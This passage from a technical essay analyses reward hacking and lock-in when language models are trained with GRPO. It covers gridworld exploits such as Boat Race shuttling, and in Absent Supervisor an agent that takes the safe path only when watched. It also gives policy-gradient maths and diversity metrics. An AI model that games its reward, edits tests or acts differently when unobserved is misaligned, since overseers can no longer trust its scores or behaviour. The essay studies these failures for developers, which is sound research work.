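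Çağatan and Zhao write that the safe path is never discovered and that the 14B model locks into the exploit before finding it. If they kept the original rewards, as the gaps suggest, the 14B model had found the safe path and was using it when doing so earned more reward. Its training was unfinished, and its observed reward was already most of the way to the maximum available. The behavior is a reward hack in the full sense, but the model was not fixated.

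The 7B model is a better candidate. Its scores look like those of an agent that always takes the short path and loses about seven points to extra moves or failed episodes. Such an agent could gain 12 points of observed reward by switching to the long path under supervision, and the 14B runs show that this training method can teach a model to do so. Better exploration might therefore have helped the 7B model, but it would have raised the intended reward to 29 at best and produced an agent that behaves differently when unobserved, which is the failure the environment tests for.

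### Boat Race: laps and the exploit pay the same

The track is a ring of eight cells, in which four corners alternate with four arrow tiles. Entering an arrow tile clockwise earns 3 points, and every step loses 1 point. A lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight steps. Moving onto an arrow tile and back off it earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two steps. Both earn half a point per step, or 25 points in 50 steps. Leike and colleagues built the environment this way and note that the exploit earns as much as driving round the track.

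Even the order of the rewards is the same. An agent that runs laps from the starting corner gains 2 points on its first step, loses 1 on its second, gains 2 on its third, and so on. An agent that shuttles between the corner and the first arrow tile receives the same sequence. The observed rewards therefore give no reason to prefer laps, whatever the method of assigning credit and however heavily it discounts later rewards.

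Çağatan and Zhao call the lap-running policy globally optimal and list the maximum observed reward as about 50. That figure fits the original 100-step episodes. A demonstration in the code of Leike and colleagues runs laps for 100 steps and earns 50 points of observed reward and 100 of intended reward, so 50 steps yield 25 and 50 points respectively. The trained agents' 22 points are therefore 88% of the maximum observed reward for 50 steps, though less than half of the listed maximum.

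Qwen3 Thinking ran laps almost without error and earned 24.1, which confirms the lower ceiling. Its 2-point lead over the trained agents is smaller than the reward for a single arrow tile, and an agent could close that gap by shuttling a little more efficiently.

Çağatan and Zhao also blame GRPO's coarse scoring, because an agent that completes most of a lap gets much the same signal as one that exploits from the start. They are right about the signal, but finer scoring would not help. If one rollout in a group ran perfect laps and the other three shuttled perfectly, all four would score 25 and every advantage would be zero. In practice, the advantages would depend on how well each rollout carried out its strategy. GRPO rescales small differences, so a rollout with 25 points among three with 22 gets the full advantage of +1.73. Laps need a change of direction at every corner, while shuttling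 needs only two alternating moves, so an unpractised model probably makes fewer mistakes when it shuttles. That would give shuttling a small early lead, which the training rule can increase.

*Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the weights in small steps can turn the intended behaviour into the hack in networks much smaller than language models. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks of fewer than 16,000 parameters on the intended reward of Boat Race until all ten ran laps. They then changed the weights step by step, choosing directions that made the behaviour as different as possible while preserving an estimate of the observed reward. Three networks ended up shuttling on one arrow tile and making no net progress. Huang and colleagues started with the intended reward because a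 network trained on the observed reward finds the exploit by itself, leaving their method nothing to discover.

The Boat Race policies may well be fixated on the hack, but they lose no reward by it, like Schwartz's students, whose key sequences were equally rewarded. The developer has to change the reward before a search for laps can succeed.

### Island Navigation: the missed goal pays more

Here the agent starts four steps from the goal and three from the nearest water. Reaching the goal scores 46 points, entering the water ends the episode with −3, and wandering until time runs out scores −50. The policies that learned to enter the water therefore got 49 fewer points of observed reward than they would have by reaching the goal.

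Çağatan and Zhao inspected the rollouts and found that the models mistook water for the goal, probably because both end the episode. They explain that training strengthened the mistake because entering the water scored better than wandering. When one rollout in a group enters the water and three wander, the rewards are −3, −50, −50 and −50, and the rollout that entered the water gets an advantage of +1.73. If one rollout reached the goal and the other three entered the water, the rewards would be 46, −3, −3 and −3, and entering the water would get a negative advantage. The policy was stuck at a poor local optimum, a strategy that earns more reward than any similar one but far less than a quite different one would.

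This is a failure of training but not a reward hack. Entering the water scores poorly, and the observed and intended rewards are both highest for reaching the goal, so an agent that maximised the observed reward would do what the designers want. Better exploration is a sensible remedy here, unlike in Boat Race.

However, the two rewards are not identical in this environment, although both the 2017 and the 2026 paper describe them that way. In the code of Leike and colleagues, a 50-point penalty for entering the water counts only towards the intended reward. The observed reward in the 2026 paper apparently lacked the penalty too, because the untrained models averaged between about −2 and −8, and an agent that kept walking into the water would have scored below −50 with the penalty. The omission matters because, with the penalty included, entering the water would lose the agent 53 points, slightly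 more than wandering, and GRPO would not have favoured it.

Distributional Shift has a similar layout but does include the penalty. Stepping on lava brings a negative reward and ends the episode (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017, *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*), and the lava lies directly between the agent and the goal. Three of the four untrained models averaged almost exactly −52, the score for walking straight ahead and entering the lava on the second step. They too began with a strong habit of heading for the wrong place, but training with the same algorithm and the same groups of four removed it at every model size.

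The comparison is not controlled, since the boards differ in other ways. Still, it resembles Sheridan and Reingold's finding that chess experts stuck with a familiar move that was good but not the best, and dropped one that lost material. Even with a head start, these models found another route when the first one lowered the observed reward.

Competence is also hard to blame for the Island Navigation failure. The models were apparently walking into the water before training began, since their untrained scores of −2 to −8 are close to −3 and far from the floor of −50, although Çağatan and Zhao describe them all as near the floor. The models walked into the water because they misread the map. The four large models read it correctly and averaged between 43.7 and 46.0 without training, and the only trained model that reached the goal was the largest.

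The smaller models were fixated only if they could have found the goal. The successful 14B run shows that a 14B model can find it. Nobody has shown that the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models can, and they may have lacked the skill to read the board.

### What the gridworld runs leave untested

The study shows that GRPO can drive small language models, at four sizes, to a high observed reward and a much lower intended one. The environment takes little enough compute for others to repeat the experiment. The study's claim about fixation needs more evidence than these results.

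Most of the fixes were tried where no strategy earned more reward than the hack. An entropy bonus could not have produced laps in Boat Race, and an exploration prompt could not have made the safe path attractive on an unwatched board. The failures in Island Navigation are more informative, because the goal there gave far more reward and yet neither step-level credit nor the weaker entropy bonus fixed the policy. The exploration prompt and the longer history seem most likely to help an agent that has misread its surroundings, but they have no reported results in that environment. In Absent Supervisor, the fixes could at most have taught a model to take the long path when watched, and checking whether they did would require separate scores for watched and unwatched episodes.

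The evidence for lock-in is also incomplete. Çağatan and Zhao state that the training rollouts never included certain strategies, but don't report how often each strategy appeared. The 14B scores in Absent Supervisor suggest that at least one of those strategies was fairly common by the end.

No run tests whether competence causes the fixation by comparing a model that has the relevant skill with a similar one that lacks it. Model size is a poor substitute for that comparison, and the results by size give the proposed explanation little support. If competence kept models from exploring, the 14B model should have been the most firmly stuck, but it did better than the 7B model in two environments. The 2017 agents also learned the same exploits without language pretraining.

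Two small changes would make these boards proper tests of fixation. The first is to add a bonus of a few points for each completed lap in Boat Race, so that shuttling would earn less observed reward than running laps instead of the same amount. Qwen3 Thinking has already shown that a language model can run the laps. The second is to replace the water in Island Navigation with walls, much as the chess researchers removed the familiar mate, and then train both the failed policies and fresh copies of the original models on the new board.

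### Pricing the alternatives in other runs

In a coding environment, a developer can make the same comparison by scoring a solution known to be correct with the program used in training. The scoring should apply every penalty used in training, such as one for long answers, and the same limits on time and steps. The developer then compares this score with the average observed reward of the rollouts that contain the hack.

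If the correct solution scores lower than the hack, the reward itself favours the hack. This happens when one of the tests requires a wrong answer, as in the task Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used. If the hack and the correct solution both get full marks, as the two leap-year programs did, the situation is the same as in Boat Race. Such ties are likely wherever a set of tests gives only a pass or a fail.

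The comparison should also account for reliability. On a pass/fail reward, a model that solves a problem honestly in 60% of its attempts averages 0.6, while a hack that never fails averages 1. Even a perfect reference solution can then mislead the developer, because it shows the reward that honest attempts could eventually reach, which can be higher than the current policy's average. The developer can estimate that average by scoring a batch of rollouts in which the policy is prompted to solve the problem without the hack, or in which the hack is blocked.

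## Work out what the training rule does with an early lead

Çağatan and Zhao attribute lock-in to a language model's prior knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the training update favours whatever the policy already samples often, so a worse strategy can come to dominate even when the policy starts with no prior knowledge.

### The push on each strategy

Suppose a policy chooses among a few whole strategies, such as a hack, a better solution and a failed attempt. Each strategy $a$ has a score $\theta_a$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

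$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

If strategy $a$ pays $r_a$, the policy's average reward is $J = \sum_a \pi_a r_a$. Policy-gradient training moves each score in the direction that raises $J$. To find that direction, raise $\theta_a$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. The probability of $a$ then rises by $\varepsilon\,\pi_a(1-\pi_a)$, and the probability of every other strategy $b$ falls by $\varepsilon\,\pi_a\pi_b$. Adding up the effects on average reward gives

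$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi_a(1-\pi_a)\,r_a - \sum_{b \neq a}\pi_a\pi_b\,r_b = \pi_a\,(r_a - J)$$

The term in brackets is the strategy's advantage, so each score changes in proportion to the strategy's probability times its advantage. The probability appears because training reinforces a strategy only when the policy samples it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same equation.

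### Equal pay

Two strategies with the same reward have the same advantage, so training reinforces the more likely one more strongly. Suppose A starts at 30% and B at 10%, both earn a reward of 1, and all other attempts fail. By the time failures have dropped to 1%, the equation gives 95% for A and 4% for B. A has gone from three times as likely as B to about 24 times as likely. A small early lead for shuttling in Boat Race could grow in this way. The process slows as failures disappear, because both advantages shrink towards zero.

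The effect depends on the form of the update. Natural policy gradient rescales the update so that each score changes by the advantage alone, without the probability factor. As Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, the ratio between equally rewarded strategies then never changes. A and B would end at about 74% and 25%. GRPO descends from Proximal Policy Optimization, which has roots in natural policy gradient, so we can't assume that it amplifies an early lead between equally rewarded strategies as strongly as the plain equation does.

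Barzdukas and colleagues come close to testing this in one experiment. They taught a small language model a mixture of policies for questions labelled by year. About 80% of the mixture answered only questions marked 2024, 15% also answered 2025, and 5% answered all three years, including 2026. They then used GRPO to train the model on questions marked 2025. The 80% policy lost its lead because it refused those questions and received no reward. The other two policies received equal reward, but the trained model still did badly on 2026 questions, as if the 15% policy had beaten the 5% one. However, the tests always took the model's most likely output, so the result would have been the same if the ratio between those two policies had stayed at three to one. Further training on 2026 questions improved performance on them, so the model could still recover from the narrowing.

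### A hack with a head start

Now suppose a hack gets a reward of 0.6 and a better solution gets 1.0. At first, the policy uses the hack in 30% of attempts, uses the better solution in 2%, and fails in the remaining 68%. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.20.

| Strategy | Probability | Advantage | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 0.30 | +0.40 | +0.120 |
| Better solution | 0.02 | +0.80 | +0.016 |
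| Failure | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.136 |

The better solution has twice the advantage, but the hack gets 7.5 times the push. Solving the equation for very small steps, with no sampling noise, gives the following course, where one unit of time is ten updates at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Time | Hack | Better solution | Failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% | 68% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 82% | 2% | 16% | 0.51 |
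| 73 | 97% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.60 |
| 250 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 0.62 |
| 273 | 49% | 49% | 1% | 0.79 |
| 305 | 5% | 95% | under 1% | 0.98 |

The hack passes 90% at about time 16, and the better solution needs roughly 17 times as long to catch up with it. In between, the better solution becomes rarer than it was at the start. Its advantage is positive throughout, so its score rises, but the hack's score rises faster and takes probability from it. The average reward rises only from 0.58 to 0.60 between times 25 and 200, then climbs steeply. A developer who stopped the run on that plateau would see a policy that seemed locked into the hack, although further training would have moved it to the better solution.

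A much larger difference in reward doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that a policy in Island Navigation enters the water (−3 points) in 90% of rollouts, wanders (−50) in 9% and reaches the goal (46) in 1%. The average is −6.7, so the push towards the water is 0.9 × 3.7 = 3.4, compared with 0.01 × 52.7 = 0.5 towards the goal. This follows from the rewards and rollout frequencies alone, without assuming any attachment to the water.

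### When honest work has the lead

An early lead can also hold back a hack. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, showed this in 2026 with a toy model based on the same gradient equation. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.8 because the imagined model can solve only 80% of its tasks, while the hack always works and earns 1.0. All other behaviour fails.

The policy learned the hack when honest work and the hack began equally likely, but it learned honest work first when the hack began much rarer. Early in training the average reward is near zero, so the training rule reinforces honest work more than the hack as long as honest work is more than 1.25 times as likely.

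With more updates, Geodesic's simulated runs switched sharply from honest work to hacking. As failures disappear, the average reward approaches 0.8, and honest work loses its advantage while the hack keeps an advantage of 0.2. In terms of observed reward, the honest policy was the one temporarily stuck. Pretrained competence could therefore protect a policy for a while if it makes honest work more likely at the start, but more training would remove that protection.

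### Why exact gradients eventually find the best strategy

Geodesic credits Barzdukas and colleagues with a proof that, under exact gradients, this eventual switch always happens. They in turn say that this part follows from the earlier work of Mei and colleagues. The proof tracks the quantity $v_a = e^{-\theta_a}$, which is small when a strategy is likely. Writing $Z$ for the sum of all the $1/v_b$, the gradient equation becomes

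$$\frac{dv_a}{dt} = -\frac{r_a - J}{Z}$$

The strategy's own probability no longer appears, so for a strategy $j$ with the highest reward and a strategy $k$ with a lower reward, the gap $v_k - v_j$ grows at the rate $(r_j - r_k)/Z$.

It remains to show that the gap grows without limit, which could fail if $Z$ increased so fast that the gap's growth died away. Barzdukas and colleagues assume this happens and derive a contradiction. Every $v$ would then settle at a finite value. If all those values were above zero, the policy would converge to a mixture of unequally paid strategies, but the gradient there is not zero, so the policy would keep changing. If some $v$ fell to zero, the equation would prevent them from falling faster than in proportion to $1/t$. Then $Z$ could grow no faster than $t$, and because the sum of $1/t$ over time has no limit, the gap would grow without limit.

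Because the best strategy's reward is never below the average, $v_j$ never rises. So $v_k$ must go to infinity, and the worse strategy's probability goes to zero. The same equation explains the result for ties, which is the new part of the proof. If A and B have the same reward, the difference between their $v$ values stays constant while both shrink, so their ratio keeps moving in favour of the strategy that started ahead.

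The theorem requires that every strategy start with some probability, however small, and that training last as long as necessary, so it isn't useful for strategies the model cannot produce.

### What sampling adds

A real run estimates each update from a limited number of rollouts, which may not include a rare strategy. In the example, when the better solution has a probability of 2%, it is missing from 0.98⁴ = 92% of groups of four and 0.98⁶⁴ = 27% of groups of 64. At its lowest probability, 1.1%, it is missing from 96% of groups of four and 49% of groups of 64. Training on a group without the better solution can still make the hack more likely and failures less likely.

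When the better solution appears among three hacks, GRPO's rescaling gives it the full advantage of +1.73. GRPO should therefore leave the plateau sooner than the table suggests, if the policy samples the better solution often enough.

Chance has the most influence at the start. If the probability stayed at 2%, the better solution would fail to appear in the first 25 groups of four about 13% of the time. In other runs it would appear several times and become more likely before the hack dominated. Geodesic simulated this with an update that is close to GRPO but omits the division by the standard deviation. Runs that began with two equally rewarded strategies at equal probability ended with very different probabilities. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the spread. In the version with honest work and hacking, some starting points that led to honest work under exact gradients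 led to the hack in some sampled runs with the same number of updates. A single run is therefore weak evidence about what a given model and reward produce.

The long-run guarantee still holds with sampled rewards in the simplest setting, a bandit, which is a problem with one choice and no later steps. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that a policy trained this way never stops trying other actions, and that with probability 1 it converges on the best action at any constant learning rate. But this holds only as the number of updates goes to infinity. The earlier *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) calls this kind of exploration "weak" and leaves good finite-time rates as an open problem. Neither result gives any assurance to a developer who can run only a few hundred updates.

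### How slow the escape can be

Mei and colleagues bounded the delay for a bandit with exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1. After $t$ updates, the average reward is at most $1/(c^2 t)$ below the best possible, where $c$ is the lowest probability of choosing the best strategy at any point in training. If $c$ is 1%, the bound is $10{,}000/t$, which is uninformative before update 10,000 because the shortfall can never exceed 1. This is an upper bound, so the actual delay may be much shorter.

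They show how much the starting point matters with three strategies that earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In the first case, the policy starts with a 5% probability of choosing the best strategy, 1% for the second-best and 94% for the worst. The second case swaps the 5% and the 1%. At their learning rate of 0.4, the gradient equation takes the best strategy to 90% after about 60 updates in the first case. In the second, the best strategy overtakes the second-best only after about 7,600 updates. *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, a companion paper by Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), proves that some sensitivity to the starting point is unavoidable when a softmax policy maximises average reward by gradient steps.

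Delays can be far longer in tasks with many steps, even without a head start. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes a chain of states with at most three actions in each. The policy begins with all actions equally likely and receives exact gradients. What it should do in one state depends on what it has learned in others, so delays compound along the chain. Ignoring constants, each main state takes at least the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places before it. If one state needs 1,000 updates, the state two places later needs about 32,000, and the state two places after that needs about 5.6 million. Li and colleagues designed the chain to be as hard as possible, and natural policy gradient avoids these compounding delays. Still, the example shows that a policy can be stuck for an impractically long time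 even when no prior skill has made it favour any action.

The baseline, which is the number the algorithm subtracts from each reward, also affects how quickly a policy commits to an action. If the baseline is very low, nearly every sampled action earns a reward above it, so the update makes that action more likely regardless of its quality. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call such updates committal in *Beyond variance reduction*. They describe a vicious cycle in which a bad update worsens the policy, and the worse policy then generates data that leads to worse updates.

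Chung and colleagues simulated a policy choosing among three options that paid 1, 0.7 and 0, with starting probabilities of roughly 0.6%, 12% and 88%. With the baseline that minimised noise, some of the 15 runs ended on the option worth 0.7. With the policy's average reward as the baseline, all 15 reached the best option. In a simpler problem with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the worthless option, and larger steps trapped more of them. Their proof that a policy can stay trapped forever covers only natural policy gradient with sampled updates, a method that escapes quickly when its gradients are exact.

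GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline, which makes it less committal than these bad cases. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) defines how committal an update rule is by how fast the probability of all other actions would vanish if the policy kept sampling one action forever. When all of GRPO's rollouts in a group use the same hack and get the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the alternatives don't lose probability. They lose it earlier, while some rollouts still fail and the hack earns more than the group average.

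### A forecast for real training runs

All these results describe idealised policies, whereas a language model has shared weights and an enormous number of possible outputs. The best evidence that the arithmetic also applies to language models is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), where the company used a similar equation to predict which behaviours would grow during GRPO-style training.

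Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction $\pi$ of rollouts and its rewards lie $g$ standard deviations above those of the alternatives. Its average advantage is then $(1-\pi)g$, and that of the alternatives is $-\pi g$. Multiplying each by its own probability gives pushes of $+g\pi(1-\pi)$ and $-g\pi(1-\pi)$. The behaviour's log-odds, $L = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$, change by the difference between the two:

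$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. Reflection AI calls this a replicator-type equation, after the equation biologists use for competing variants in a population. In the classical version, the log-odds change at a steady rate no matter how rare the variant is. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ makes rare behaviours grow much more slowly than they would in that version. With the same $g$, a behaviour that starts at 2% takes about 16 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 30%, and one that starts at 0.2% takes about 140 times as long.

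Reflection AI measured the starting frequency and $g$ from a few dozen scored groups before training, and fitted the constant on one completed run. A related equation predicts that reward rises faster when rewards within a group vary more. Across 318 training runs, its predictions for the separate parts of the reward correlated with the actual gains at $r = 0.79$ (about 62% of variance explained). A forecast based only on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct, reached $r = 0.46$ (about 21%).

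The equation for behaviours also predicted whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The company used it to design filters and reward changes to counter habits such as unnecessary formatting.

This is good evidence that starting frequency and relative reward together explain much of what training does to a real model. It is less direct evidence about hacks that block better strategies, because the correlation concerns gains in reward and the behaviours the company names are mostly matters of style. *SimHack* (2026) studies hacking directly. It fits a model of changing behaviour to completed runs, then simulates a new training recipe many times to estimate when hacking would begin. The simulations give a range of possible start times, as one would expect if chance in the early samples matters.

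### Observations that would separate the two explanations

These equations have no term for attention or understanding, so lock-in during training is not by itself evidence of anything like the Einstellung effect. Pretraining still matters because it sets the starting probabilities, and competence may well be why a hack starts at 30% rather than 3%. But if competence matters only through the starting probability, anything else that raised it by the same amount would do the same harm.

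The mechanism that Bilalić and colleagues propose for chess players operates within a single attempt, without reward or repetition. If language models have a similar mechanism, it should be visible while their weights are frozen. To test this, a developer can close the loophole in the worked example and sample the untrained model again. If the hack had only been using up 30% of the attempts, the better solution's share should rise from 2% to 2/70, or about 3%. A rise to 20% would suggest that the hack's presence had been suppressing the search for better solutions, as the smothered mate did for the chess players. Any edit to a prompt can shift a model's answers, so the test also needs a control with an equally small but irrelevant change.

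The training rule also makes numerical predictions that a developer can test. The developer can count how often each strategy appears in the first few batches and what it earns, then solve the equation. Two models with the same starting frequencies and rewards should follow the same average course, even if one is far more capable. If the alternatives disappear faster in the more capable model, its competence has some effect beyond supplying the head start. If the frequencies are reversed, so that the better solution starts at 30% and the hack at 2%, the better solution should quickly become dominant in both models.

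A mismatch between training and the equation would still not prove that a model has human-like fixation. The equation leaves out the fact that, in a real network, an update that strengthens one strategy can also strengthen or weaken others that use the same weights. The test with frozen weights avoids this problem because it involves no updates.

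## Measure whether the policy is narrowing

To predict which strategy will dominate, a developer needs to know how often the policy uses each one and the reward for each. Training logs usually contain the average reward and the token entropy, but a developer can't tell from these whether an alternative strategy has disappeared. Four measures together are better for detecting policy collapse, the loss of variety in what a policy samples.

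| Measure | What a fall can mean | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | The wording, and perhaps the strategy, has become more uniform | Whether varied wording leads to different actions |
| Pass@k at large k | Some problems have gone out of reach | Lost alternatives on problems the policy still solves |
| Number of distinct strategies | The policy has dropped some approaches | Strategies that are very rare or that nobody thought to list |
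| Spread of rewards within a group | The rollouts all earn about the same | Whether they share a success, a failure or a hack |

### Token entropy

Entropy collapse is a steep fall in token entropy to a very low level, usually early in training. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui and colleagues (2025) saw it consistently in runs with no measures to prevent it. The experiments covered eleven models from four families, according to a June 2025 blog post of the same title. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

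Cui and colleagues fitted this relationship with an equation:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is performance on test problems, $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and $H$ is entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The term $e^H$ is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. It equals 1 at zero entropy, so performance can't exceed $b - a$, and a developer can estimate that ceiling before training ends. At low entropy $e^H$ is close to $1 + H$, so the gain is roughly proportional to the entropy lost, as in the figures of 73% and 76%. But the equation doesn't show that falling entropy causes the ceiling, since a model may also become more certain because it has become more accurate.

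The same paper explains why entropy falls. An update lowers entropy when the high-advantage tokens are mostly ones the policy already favours, and raises it when they are mostly unlikely ones. Favoured tokens usually have higher advantages, so entropy usually declines. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise traces the decline mainly to tokens with positive advantages. It also found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy.

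This kind of training can raise entropy without an explicit bonus. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, concludes that it cannot, but that does not hold as a general rule. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports rising entropy in a mathematics model trained on random rewards without clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Entropy also rises in the previous section's example of a hack with a head start. The entropy of the choice among strategies starts at 1.0 bits, falls to 0.2 while the hack dominates, and then climbs to about 1.1 as the better solution catches up, because an unlikely strategy now has the high advantage. A late rise in entropy can therefore mean that a policy is moving away from a hack.

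*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats entropy as the main diagnostic of stability. Entropy is easy to log and useful for that purpose, but it is not enough on its own to identify lock-in.

### Pass@k

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose that half the problems in a test set are easier and half are harder, and that training changes the success rates as follows.

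| | Success per attempt, easier half | Success per attempt, harder half | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 4% | 22% | 51% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0.5% | 40% | 51% | 64% |

Training nearly doubles pass@1, but the two models tie at four attempts, and the untrained model is far ahead at 64. The improvement on the easier half adds nothing to pass@64, because a model that succeeds 40% of the time is already almost certain to succeed at least once in 64 attempts. On the harder half, the drop from 4% to 0.5% lowers overall pass@1 by less than two points but cuts the chance of solving a given problem within 64 attempts from 93% to 27%.

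To estimate pass@k for a problem, a developer samples $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, and counts the $c$ correct ones. The standard estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain a correct one.

In a run that may contain a hack, pass@k depends on what counts as correct. If the scoring program accepts the hack, a policy that always uses it gets 100% at every k. The developer should therefore calculate pass@k once with the training score and once with hidden tests or another proxy for the intended reward.

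### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The best-known use of pass@k is in a dispute over what reinforcement learning teaches a language model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

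Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes correct solutions more frequent without adding reasoning patterns that the original model lacks. A model that guesses often enough can reach the right number by luck, so they read each model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

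Lower entropy explained only part of the loss. The researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which spreads probability more evenly, until its entropy matched the original model's, but the trained model still did worse at large k.

They left open whether more training would change the result. The ProRL project argued that prolonged training does let models find new solutions. But longer training does not always do this. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer.) Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

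Their explanation starts from the rate at which pass@k rises with $p$, which is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. If one of a problem's eight rollouts is correct, that suggests $p$ is about 1/8. Pass@256 is then already within about $10^{-15}$ of 1, so further updates on that problem cannot noticeably raise it. Those updates can still concentrate the policy on the solutions it already produces most often and make it unable to solve other problems. During the run, problems with at least seven of eight rollouts correct grew from 16% to 64% of the total training weight.

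Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO gets no signal from such groups, but their training rule lowered the probability of every failed attempt. Pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. The researchers also tracked the problems that the original model had never solved in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell, which hid the gains.

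*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a model learned to solve programming problems it had failed at first. The cut-off was 16 failed attempts, which is weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing 16 times in a row. Even 256 failures aren't proof, since a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 77% chance of failing that many times in a row.

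The argument was still going in November 2026, when *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* concluded that the gains come from changes in the distribution of final outputs, while the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors stay much the same. The measurements on the two sides are compatible. Ordinary training often lowers pass@k at large k, but some problems still go from no observed successes to some. It is still unsettled whether those successes reflect new abilities or very rare old ones, and no finite number of samples can settle it. The studies by Yue, Chen and Runwal and their colleagues used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the leading systems of late 2026.

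The distinction matters little in practice to a developer worried about fixation, because a strategy with a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing on each attempt has only an 18% chance of appearing at all in 500 groups of four attempts.

### Count strategies, not just successes

Pass@k can stay level while the variety of solutions falls. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks. Pass@64 rose only from 75.4% to 76.0%, but the rate of distinct calculation sequences among rollouts fell from 78% to 44%. On one word problem about cookies, the original model worked backwards from the final total in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The trained model also solved the problem, but it didn't work backwards in any of its 64 attempts.

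In their main experiment, Zhou and Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model with Proximal Policy Optimization on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure what share a policy found.

| Update | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Valid solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 7.6% | 9.7% |
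| 50 | 5.1% | 50.0% | 33.7% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 11.1% |

Whether a policy appears to have narrowed depends on which earlier version it is compared with. The policy lost two thirds of its range between updates 50 and 275, but a comparison of updates 0 and 275 shows no loss, because the untrained model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in a valid format and so found few solutions of any kind. A developer who compares only the first and last versions of a model can miss narrowing that happened in between, so versions from early in the run are worth saving.

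Zhou and Li also tested whether the policy had forgotten the missing solutions or just no longer started them. They grouped solutions by first number and first operation, and found 28 groups that the policy had used at update 50 but never produced in 320 attempts at update 275. When they began the answer with a group's first number and operation and let the policy continue, it reached a valid solution in that group 53% of the time. The same test at update 50 gave 48%, a difference within the margin of error.

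The policy still had the skill but no longer produced the first step, much like the chess players who found the shorter mate as soon as the familiar one was gone. Developers can therefore test whether a policy can still carry out an alternative by writing its first step into a rollout and seeing whether the policy finishes the task, which takes little compute. Success is informative, but failure is less informative in long tasks. A Countdown solution needs only six to ten more tokens after the first step, whereas an agent has many later chances to go wrong.

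An agent's strategies should be defined by its actions. *ENVS* groups actions by type and rough screen position, measures the entropy $H$ of the resulting distribution in bits, and reports $2^H$ as the effective number of actions. For a coding agent, useful categories might be general solutions, special-casing and edits to the tests. Someone should also read a sample of rollouts, because counting by category misses hacks that nobody has listed.

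The number of rollouts limits which strategies a count can detect. A strategy that the policy uses 1% of the time has a 47% chance of appearing in 64 rollouts. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 rollouts.

### The Echo Trap

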